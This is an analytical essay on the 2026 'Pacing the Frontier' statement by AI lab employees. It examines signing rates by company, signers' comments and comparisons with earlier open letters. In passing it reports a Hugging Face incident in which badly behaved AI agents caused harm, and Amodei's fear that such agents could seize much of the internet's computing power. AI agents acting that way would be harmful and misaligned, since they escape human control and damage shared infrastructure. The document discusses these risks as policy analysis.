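*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It argues that nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress, but that there is "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society may therefore need more time to deal with the dangers. But companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no way to slow them all down together. The signers ask only that the US government support an international effort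 to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

Axios called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose two labs each rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 4. Each gets 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down, since slowing down makes the world safer. If only one slows down, it falls behind and gets 0, while its rival gets 4. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. They could each get 3 only through an agreement that both could check and enforce. Employees in this position can sincerely ask for a way to slow down while working as fast as they can.

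The signers don't say what the tools would be. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Some experts she cites suggest a deal like nuclear arms agreements. Mowshowitz pointed to research showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its operator reports enough detail. In principle, an inspector could use this to check what a company's computers had been doing.

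Nor do they ask any company to pause or slow down now. They don't say how fast would be too fast or who should decide, and they offer no evidence that would persuade a sceptical lawmaker. Some news coverage missed the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) attributed to more than a thousand people a belief that many of them may not hold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and "they don't want a pause". (Some of them do, as their comments show.)

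### Who signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified signatories" on 30 July, so the organisers seem to have checked who was signing, but it is unclear how. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he signed with his real name and the organisers chose to list his pseudonym, so they evidently knew who he was. The organisers also interpreted "employees of frontier AI companies" loosely, since one signer works for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and another is a consultant to Anthropic.

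The number of signers grew quickly at first, then more slowly. It reached 1,224 the day after the launch and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. That is the latest exact figure, though two days later a US congressman's office put the number at "more than 1,300".

A complete copy of the list from the evening of 28 July has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The table combines this list with signing rates that the AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated the same evening, which Mowshowitz quotes. The shares of anonymous signers are approximate.

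| Employer | Signers, 28 July | Anonymous | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Trask's signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 24% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 17% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 35% | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 18% | – | – | – |

The other 18 signers came from smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines, Inherent and Mistral, and from Microsoft and Amazon.

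Trask's rates are rough because anyone can name a company as their employer on LinkedIn, and people who leave a job don't always update their profiles. LinkedIn's counts may also include contractors, and they omit staff without a profile. Its figure for OpenAI is more than twice the 4,500 employees the company had earlier in 2026. Recent hiring may explain some of the difference, but if OpenAI still had 4,500 employees in July, its signing rate was about 7%.

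Trask calculated the rate for Google DeepMind by dividing the signers from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. This makes the rate too high, because the signers include people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. But LinkedIn shows nearly twice as many DeepMind employees as the 5,600 reported in March 2025, and if LinkedIn is overcounting, that makes the rate too low. The two errors would partly cancel out, so 1.9% may happen to be close to the true rate.

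Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which could have counted people twice if they also left a comment. This matters little, because his counts exceed those in the complete list by at most 20, and some of the extra people probably signed later that evening.

Anthropic almost certainly had the highest signing rate of the three. Its rate would fall to OpenAI's 7% only if it had more than 7,000 employees, and LinkedIn shows fewer than 6,000. Meta's rate is much less informative because most of its staff don't work on advanced AI. According to *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026), the company had 75,472 employees at the end of June, so fewer than one in a thousand signed.

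The anonymous signatures don't follow the pattern that fear of management would produce. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement himself, yet about a quarter of its signers withheld their names, a larger share than at Meta, whose chief executive has never supported it. Some signers may have stayed anonymous because they dislike publicity or expect abuse online. Meta employees who feared their managers may also have decided not to sign at all, leaving a short list of fairly bold people. Google's signers were the most likely to stay anonymous, and Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, is not known to have endorsed the statement.

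### Senior signers and missing chief executives

Dario Amodei was the only chief executive of a major lab to sign. Four other Anthropic co-founders also signed: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Mann had told a reporter in 2023 that he was not too concerned. OpenAI's signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Google DeepMind's most senior signers were Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment. Meta's signers included Shengjia Zhao, its chief AI scientist, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had also signed by 2 August.

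Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were not on the 28 July list of signatories, and neither was anyone from xAI. Of the four chief executives, only Zuckerberg has made clear that he disagrees with the statement. Altman told reporters on 29 July that slowing AI as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in her comment on the statement that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Musk backed Amodei's call in September for an actual slowdown. Chief executives may have reasons other than disagreement for not signing, such as wanting to negotiate with the government in private or to avoid appearing to follow a rival.

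The list also includes many people well below this level, such as recruiters, salespeople and a content producer at Meta. The signatories hold a broader range of jobs than those of the 2023 extinction statement.

Many of the signers build the models whose progress they want to be able to slow. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". He wasn't sure where the trend would end, but thought it prudent to be able to slow down. His comment is more informative than his signature because it describes something he can see at work that outsiders can't.

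### What the companies' approval changes

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, as The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported.

Because Anthropic's leaders approved of the statement, each of the 533 signatures from Anthropic employees is weaker evidence of worry than a signature on a letter the company opposed. An Anthropic salesperson with no strong views on automated AI research could sign to show team spirit.

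Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording. A company is unlikely to help write a text that embarrasses it, so by signing, employees could express only concerns that their employer would accept. After the Hugging Face breach, Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt its work until it had fixed severe safety problems. An OpenAI employee who agreed with him and a colleague who thought the company was behaving well could both sign the statement, and readers couldn't tell their signatures apart. Any criticism of an employer is in the comments, and there is very little of it. Swante Scholz of Google came closest, writing that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

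The Meta signatures are better evidence of what signers believe. On the day the statement appeared, Zuckerberg published a Wall Street Journal op-ed about AI's future that Ortutay called "glowing", so Meta employees who signed could expect no credit from him. They did have some protection because the company's chief AI scientist had also signed.

If signing was safe and even welcome at OpenAI and Anthropic, it's unclear why at least nine in ten of their employees didn't sign. With earlier letters, a plausible explanation was that most staff had never heard of them. Far more than 4% of the biggest names signed this statement, so Mowshowitz suspected a similar explanation, that the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

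But that explanation works only until the launch. After 28 July, hardly anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic could have missed a statement that their company had endorsed and the press had covered widely. The list was still open, and Mowshowitz was urging lab employees to sign. Over the next five days, the total rose by 190, or 17%. If thousands of employees had agreed with the statement but not known about it, the total should have risen much faster.

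So most of those who hadn't signed by August either disagreed with the statement or didn't think it worth signing. The second group could be large, because the first few hundred signers could hope to make news, whereas the 1,300th added almost nothing. If a fifth of the Anthropic employees who agreed with the statement signed it, about half the company agreed, but if half of them signed, only about a fifth of the company agreed. The slow growth in signatures in August doesn't show which estimate is closer.

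### What the signers wrote

By the evening of 28 July, 70 signers had added comments, all in a personal capacity. The comments show how much signers' views differed, but not how common each view was, because the commenters were only 6% of all signers and were probably more opinionated than the rest.

Some signers wanted much more than the statement requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and should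 build the trust and infrastructure for it now.

Other signatories wanted only the option to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the pace of progress was dangerous yet, but he expected that automated research might make it dangerous within a couple of years. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, but he signed because he thought the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.

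A third group signed despite doubts about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought attempting it would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a researched plan to one improvised in a crisis. Song called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and wrote that the world might never need it. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while its competitors advanced. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, described his endorsement as conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture (companies bending rules to their own advantage) and was wary of how governments might use AI.

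The OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes about annoying followers who want faster AI development also wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to keep a pause from becoming permanent. Gao and this colleague agree that a tool for pacing AI would be useful, but they would probably use it very differently.

The signers also meant different things by slowing down. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that it meant shifting more research and development towards safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta signed the request for tools but thought people would need much more clarity about what pacing the frontier meant, and she supported international cooperation to define it.

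All these people accepted a text that mentions a real risk of losing control of AI, and thought preparation was worthwhile. They didn't have to believe automated research was near to sign, because the statement attributes that belief to "the world's leading AI companies".

The number of signatures is therefore not enough to support Mowshowitz's conclusion that many lab employees are terrified. Some comments do support it. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that he was "quite scared" of the pace of progress. An anonymous colleague was terrified by how unprepared society was, and said that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would be advancing beyond human control "in two years or four". But few signers wrote anything like this, and Hadfield and Kratzer sound concerned rather than terrified.

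### Clear wording or more names

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, went through the statement clause by clause. He thought it was "decent by the standards of 2024" but far too soft. The statement's first sentence says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is closer to 10% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would introduce the problem by praising how the bridge might improve the commute.

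He also thought some phrases would mean different things to signers and the public. The public will probably take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but he suspected that some signers meant machines that improve themselves until they crowd humanity out. He thought "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against such machines, and that mentioning them made the problem look manageable by ordinary means. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

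Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He too thought the first sentence was weak, and he preferred Soares's version of the clause about buying time. But he believed that the word "stop" would have driven away many signers, and that the ambiguity was deliberate and wise. He thought the drafters couldn't have strengthened the statement without losing signers or added signers without weakening it. He also defended the reference to existing government work on monitoring AI models. Soares read it as a pretence that the companies had things under control, but Mowshowitz saw it as a way to win White House support for the idea by tying it to existing administration policy.

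The comments suggest that Mowshowitz was right about the lost signatures. The OpenAI employee who opposed stopping would hardly have signed Soares's version, and Song and Sawyer might well have refused too. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 used stronger language and found only 15 signers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (Wording isn't the only difference between the two, since that statement had no support from the companies and came before the Hugging Face breach.)

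Soares's objection still matters as a point about what employees believe. A mild text with 1,134 names is probably more useful politically than a blunt one with 100, because a lawmaker will notice the number first, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,134 would have signed the blunt one. The drafters could have found out by adding an optional second sentence, perhaps Soares's own, and publishing a separate count for it. That might have hurt the statement politically, because a low second count would have given opponents something to quote.

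A signature on a mild statement doesn't rule out a stronger view, as Amodei's case shows. In July he signed a statement that asked nobody to slow down. About six weeks later he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace". He may have changed his mind in between, or he may already have held the stronger view in July and signed the version that others would accept.

### Self-interest and "doom"

A slowdown that covered every company might suit the leaders, because challengers would find it harder to overtake them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei meant this as reassurance, but a smaller rival could read it as the whole purpose of the slowdown. He also acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

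The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, makes the suspicion more plausible. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, a letter backed by Microsoft and eventually signed by 235 companies, including OpenAI, defended both open-weight models and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, which helps weaker developers catch up with stronger ones. Willison noted that Anthropic didn't sign. In its own response, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

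However, limits on the most advanced AI would affect the leading companies first, and a follower could use the time to catch up. Automated research might let a leader pull further ahead, so a lab that expected to win the race would give up a lot by slowing down. The companies' investors are paying for rapid progress, and Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. Whether pacing would help or hurt the leaders depends on the specific rules, which nobody has written.

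For most individual signers, the financial motive is as weak as it was in 2023, and a wish to please managers doesn't explain the signatures from Meta.

In Meta's August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg complained about a different kind of statement from AI developers. He called it surprising that the discourse from many of them was "so filled with doom", and he didn't understand why anyone who believed that AI would eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. This resembles the older question of why the signers of the extinction statement kept working on AI, to which the prisoner's dilemma is one answer.

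Zuckerberg's complaint doesn't fit *Pacing the Frontier* very well, because the statement begins with the hope of a better future and doesn't mention jobs. He was more likely objecting to the essays and interviews in which other chief executives describe disasters. His complaint is still useful evidence, because he dislikes the message yet treated the gloom as common among AI developers. He had no reason to exaggerate how worried his competitors' staff sound, unless he wanted to make Meta look cheerful by comparison.

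Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was more worried about centralised power than about any of the specific risks others discuss. His essay warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* called the essay self-serving because its policy proposals, such as faster approval for data centres and legal protection for distillation, closely match Meta's commercial interests. Platformer's columnist has disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. A critic quoted in Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is valuable but thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

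Both sides, then, hold views that suit their businesses, as they did in 2023. But Song and Zhao signed the statement while working for Zuckerberg, so people within Meta also disagree with each other.

### From August to December

Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement on 4 August and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signers had not asked for mandatory rules, and some, such as Krisciunas, might not welcome them.

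In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, quit and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Quitting was a much bigger sacrifice than signing. The July list doesn't distinguish him from the hundreds of colleagues who signed and stayed, and his resignation doesn't show how many of them felt as strongly.

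Amodei published his essay days later. Two things had persuaded him that preparing to slow down was no longer enough. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly behaved AI agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing power. He also wrote that he had thought a pause in 2023 pointless because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from studying them, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time.

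He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

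Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. A lab can take that step alone, but the other two require the kind of tools the July signers had requested.

Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing development. OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, but had released it by early November.

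Zuckerberg rejected the plan on 16 September. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace. He said that Meta had held back an AI agent for several months, and that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He thus denied the central premise of *Pacing the Frontier*, that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

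Zuckerberg is partly right, since the delays at Meta and OpenAI show that a lab can postpone a product by itself. But a company that holds back one product for a few months can keep developing the next one. The signers were worried about the research behind the products, where a lab that slows down for long may never catch up. He advised labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. If every lab did this, the signers would have much of what they wanted, but he offered no way to ensure it.

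By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress borrowed the statement's title for *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged both governments to discuss the idea. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, however, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

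In early December, Amodei still said a slowdown would require coordination among the major powers. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last. He preferred broader measures, including national regulations, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation.

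## What the letters show when set side by side

The four main letters differed in what they asked for, their support from employers and who could sign them. The table below shows these differences alongside the signing rates. The rates include only current employees, and those for September 2024 are based on estimated headcounts.

| | Extinction statement | Right-to-warn letter | SB 1047 letter | July 2026 statement |
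|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 May 2023 | 4 June 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 28 July 2026 |
| Demand | Make extinction risk a global priority | Let staff criticise AI companies | Sign a state safety bill | Develop ways of slowing AI |
| Employers' stance | Chief executives of all three labs below signed | No lab endorsed it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured it | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
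| Lab signatories | At least 108 at the three labs | 13 | 113 to about 120 | 1,134 on the first evening |
| Anonymous | None | 46% | Some | 24% |
| Former staff | None | 62% | Some | None |
| Anthropic signing rate | 9.4% | 0% | Unknown | 9.8% |
| OpenAI signing rate | 5.8% | 0.5% | About 1% | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind signing rate | 2.6% | Under 0.1% | About 0.4% | 1.9% |

OpenAI's rate for July 2026 uses its LinkedIn headcount, and would be about 7% with the lower figure of 4,500 employees.

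### From 13 signatures to more than 1,300

The number of signers on each letter can't show whether concern inside the labs has grown, though it may well have. The July 2026 statement had a hundred times as many signers as the right-to-warn letter, and Fortune (2026) presented it as a result of growing concern inside the labs. But the right-to-warn letter had 13 signers, a year after at least 108 people from three labs signed the extinction statement, and concern among lab employees is unlikely to have fallen that much in between.

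Four current OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter in June 2024, and 330 signed the July 2026 letter, about 80 times as many. The company's staff grew between six and fourteen times over roughly the same period, depending on which headcount is right, so the signing rate also rose between six and fourteen times. But the rate had fallen about twelvefold between the extinction statement and the right-to-warn letter, even though many of the staff were the same people. This suggests that a different letter can change the signing rate by about as much as it later rose, without anyone becoming more worried.

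At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the July statement had about 70 times as many signers as the Future of Life Institute had found for its call to ban superintelligence less than a year earlier. Employees' worry about AI can't have risen seventyfold in that time, even allowing for the Hugging Face breach. Wording and employer approval probably account for much of the difference.

The organisers of the right-to-warn letter seem to have approached only a few people, whereas the July statement was open to any lab employee who found its website. The *Pacing the Frontier* web page shows 20 names before the rest, starting with the heads of science at Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a hesitant engineer at one of those companies could see that someone very senior had already signed.

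The 2023 and 2026 statements are easier to compare because leading labs approved of both. About 3.4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the first (108 of roughly 3,160). About 4% of staff signed the second (1,095 of 26,259), according to Andrew Trask's total, which Mowshowitz quotes. The number of signatures rose tenfold, but the signing rate barely changed.

Even this comparison has problems. The 2023 figure includes people who signed in the 16 months after the launch, while the 2026 figure comes from the first day. The day after the 2023 launch, the visible signers made up only about 1.8% of staff. The 2023 organisers also published only names that met a certain standard, and their list has no anonymous signers. Without anonymous signers, the 2026 rate would fall to about 3%. Depending on the adjustments, the rate either stayed level or roughly doubled.

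Axios wrote that co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly taking up the campaign to slow AI, which AI sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres had once led. By 2026, Jared Kaplan, John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and Mark Chen were willing to ask publicly for a way to slow down. Axios's account fairly describes that demand, but all four were already worried about AI in 2023, when they signed the extinction statement.

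Better evidence that concern has grown comes from people describing how their own views or work have changed. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote his own code a year earlier but now leaves that to Claude, and he doesn't think the world is ready for AI development that involves almost no people. These are only a few comments, but unlike the totals on two different letters, they describe the same person at two different times.

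### What the 2026 signing rates allow

Anthropic's signing rate in July 2026 was five times Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's staff may be five times as likely to agree with the statement, or the statement may have reached more of them and been easier for them to sign. Either explanation can produce the same figures, because the signing rate is the share of staff who saw the statement, multiplied by the share of those who agreed with it and the share of those who agreed who were willing to sign.

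If 60% of the staff at every company agreed, reach × willingness at each company was its signing rate divided by 0.6, which gives 16% for Anthropic. If reach × willingness was instead 16% at every company, the share of staff who agreed at each one was its signing rate divided by 0.16.

| Company | Signing rate | Reach × willingness, if 60% agreed everywhere | Share who agreed, if reach × willingness was 16% everywhere |
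|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 16% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 5.6% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 3.2% | 12% |

Both cases are believable. At Anthropic, half the staff might have heard of the statement by that evening, and a third of those who had heard of it and agreed with it might have signed, which gives roughly 16%. At Google DeepMind, a fifth might have heard of it, and a sixth of those who had heard and agreed might have signed, which gives about 3%. OpenAI's position depends heavily on its headcount. If it had only 4,500 employees, its reach × willingness in the first case would be about 12%, not far below Anthropic's.

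Some evidence suggests that Google employees were less willing to sign the statement, or less likely to hear of it. Their company hadn't endorsed it, and those who did sign were the most likely to withhold their names. Google employees are not especially reluctant to sign letters in general. In an early count of the February 2026 letter about military AI, Axios found roughly four times as many signers from Google as from OpenAI, whereas in July OpenAI had more.

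The two companies can't have changed size enough in five months to explain that. OpenAI's endorsement may have made its staff more willing to sign in July, so agreement at the two companies could still be similar. But Google's employees may also care more about military uses of AI than about the pace of research, in which case their lower signing rate would reflect a real difference in opinion.

Other evidence points to a real difference between Anthropic and its rivals. Anthropic also had the highest signing rate for the superintelligence statement, which no lab had approved, so employer endorsement can't explain that gap. But only six Anthropic employees signed, and they might reasonably have expected their managers to be more tolerant than those at other labs of a letter about AI risk, even one they hadn't endorsed.

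Agreement is probably higher at Anthropic, but by less than the fivefold gap in signing rates suggests. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff at each company, using the exact text of the July statement, would measure the difference much better. It would include people who hadn't heard of the statement, and few respondents would have a reason to hide their views. An easier test would be to break down the later signers by employer. If Google's rate was low mainly because employees hadn't heard of the statement, its number of signers should have grown faster than Anthropic's after newspapers covered the launch.

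### Repeat signers

The most complete copy of the Center for AI Safety list has 129 people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Google staff outside DeepMind. Forty-one of them also signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name on its first evening.

| Employer in 2023 | Signed in 2023 | Signed again by name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 19 |
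| Rest of Google | 21 | 2 |

The true number is probably higher than 41. Some of the 267 anonymous signers may have signed in 2023 too, and the 2023 list breaks off before the end. Others signed late, such as Sutskever, whose name Willison (2026) found on the July statement by 2 August. A few matches could be different people with the same name, but most of the 41 have distinctive names or recognisable jobs.

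The 2023 signers were eight times as likely to sign in 2026 as other lab employees, even though some had left the labs and could no longer sign. At the other employees' rate of about 4%, five of them would have signed. Their concern may have lasted, but they may also be the sort of people who sign letters, or know the people who organise them. Matching names between the letters can't distinguish between these explanations.

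The overlap is even larger in the letters that employers did not support. Five of the seven named signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had signed the extinction statement: Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Nanda and Saunders signed again in 2026, as did Daniel Ziegler, who is not on the visible 2023 list. Kokotajlo could not sign in 2026 because he no longer worked for a lab.

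The signers of the September 2024 letter are harder to trace because news reports name only a few of them. Axios and Tech.co together name six: Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike, Rob Keele, Chris Olah, Kokotajlo and Saunders. All except Keele had signed in 2023, but journalists picked well-known people, so the overlap among the other hundred or so signers was probably smaller. Saunders is the only person known to have signed all four letters. He was at OpenAI for the first, had left by the second and was working at Anthropic by the fourth.

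These people form a core of committed signers, but they differ on how likely catastrophe is. Kokotajlo put the chance at 70%. Evan Hubinger, who signed in both 2023 and 2026 and leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, has cited a figure of roughly 10%, according to Fortune.

The core makes up only a small part of the 2026 list. About 95% of the 867 named signers do not appear on the visible 2023 list. Most of them probably weren't at a lab in 2023, so most of the names would be new even if nobody had changed their mind. The three labs had about 3,160 employees then and between 15,000 and 26,000 by July 2026, so about four-fifths or more of the staff had arrived in between.

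Some of the new arrivals were worried before they joined. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement as professors at Berkeley, and Joe Carlsmith signed it while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In 2026 they signed as employees of Meta, Google and Anthropic respectively. Their concern can't have come from their new colleagues or from a wish to please their new managers.

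Of the 41 repeat signers, 18 now work at Anthropic, 16 at Google, six at OpenAI and one at Thinking Machines. Ten have changed companies since 2023. Eight of them moved to Anthropic, four from OpenAI and four from Google DeepMind. No repeat signer has left Anthropic for another lab.

This fits the idea that worried people gather at Anthropic, which would help explain its high signing rate. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic was hiring extremely fast and its staff were the most likely to sign in 2026. A worried researcher who moved from Google to OpenAI and didn't sign because fewer of her new colleagues were signing would not appear among the repeat signers.

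### Safety staff and everyone else

If only safety teams were worried, the signatures would show less about the labs as a whole. The job titles on the July list can show whether other employees were worried too, although most signers gave no useful title. The counts below are approximate because some jobs fit more than one group.

| Title given by named signers, 28 July 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety | 42 |
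| Security or evaluations | 10 |
| Capabilities, such as training or robotics | 36 |
| Product | 20 |
| Sales or operations | 23 |
| Policy | 5 |
| Executives and heads of research | 13 |
| Generic, such as "Member of Technical Staff" | 335 |
| None | 383 |

Only 149 of the 867 named signers, or 17%, gave a title that identifies their kind of work. Of these, 42 work on safety. Even if every signer with a generic or missing title also worked on safety, about 100 people with other jobs would remain. Some signers with generic titles work on making AI more capable. Nicholas Joseph, for example, leads pretraining at Anthropic but is listed only as a "Member of Technical Staff".

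Safety staff may still have been much more likely to sign than their colleagues. If they were 10% of the workforce and 28% of the signers (their share of the informative titles), they signed at about three and a half times the rate of everyone else. The labs don't publish team sizes, so the real ratio could be very different. Safety staff may also be more likely to name their team.

Meta is a useful test because most of its signers gave specific titles and its management had not endorsed the statement. Of the roughly 43 named Meta signers who gave a title, 18 worked in safety, security or evaluations. That is a far larger share than those jobs could plausibly make up of Meta's workforce, so people in them were more likely to be concerned enough to sign without the company's support. But the other 25 or so included data engineers, a network engineer and a content producer, who had no obvious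 professional interest in promoting AI safety.

The signatures from product, sales and operations staff are harder to interpret. Only two people in product or sales at the three labs signed in 2023, compared with 43 in product, sales and operations in July 2026. Most of the 43 worked at companies that had endorsed the statement, and an account executive may sign because her colleagues are signing. She also knows less about automated AI research than someone who does it, so even if she is sincere, her signature is weaker evidence about the technology.

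Some people outside research also hold strong views. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, left one of the bleakest comments on the list. She wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

### People who did not sign

At Anthropic, the company with the highest signing rate, about 5,000 employees had not signed by the evening of 28 July. Not signing is very weak evidence that a person disagreed with the statement. If 60% of Anthropic's staff agreed with it and only people who agreed signed it, then about 56% of those who didn't sign also agreed. Under the same assumptions, the figure for Google DeepMind is 59%.

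A missing signature is stronger evidence that an employee doesn't agree when most of those who do agree have signed. If only 15% of Anthropic's staff agreed, then about two-thirds of those who agreed signed, and about 6% of the non-signers agreed. To judge how strong this evidence is, an observer would need to know how many employees agreed, but that is usually what the observer is trying to find out.

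The signatures of Anthropic's co-founders show that a person's absence from a list is unreliable evidence of their beliefs. Eight co-founders appear by name on the 2023 list, the first-day 2026 list or both. Dario Amodei, Kaplan and Olah are on both. Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish are only on the 2023 list, and Jack Clark and Benjamin Mann are only on the 2026 list. Mann may have become more worried after 2023, but Clark was already briefing Congress about AI risk that year. The three whose names are missing from the 2026 list may have signed anonymously or later, or thought it unnecessary to sign once Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

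No xAI employees were on the first-day list. A company with 1,000 employees signing at Google DeepMind's rate would have supplied about 19 names, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the absence. But any one of three things could: almost nobody at xAI saw the letter, almost nobody agreed with it, or almost nobody was willing to sign it.

Not signing is stronger evidence against intense fear than against mild agreement. Someone who vaguely approved of the July statement might never get round to signing, but someone who thought AI might soon kill her family had a strong reason to spend a minute on it, particularly at a company that had endorsed it. If Anthropic's share of the list stayed the same, about 11% of its staff had signed by 2 August. If everyone there had heard of the statement by then, and 70% of the very frightened employees had signed, at most about 16% of the staff were that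 frightened. The figure would be lower if some of the signers were only mildly concerned.

That ceiling depends heavily on the guess that 70% of very frightened employees signed. Some might have refused because they thought the text far too weak, as Nate Soares did, distrusted the US government with the job, or considered open letters a waste of time. If only 30% of very frightened employees signed, as many as 37% of Anthropic's staff could have been very frightened. Still, it is hard to argue that most of the company was very frightened unless such people were surprisingly unlikely to sign.

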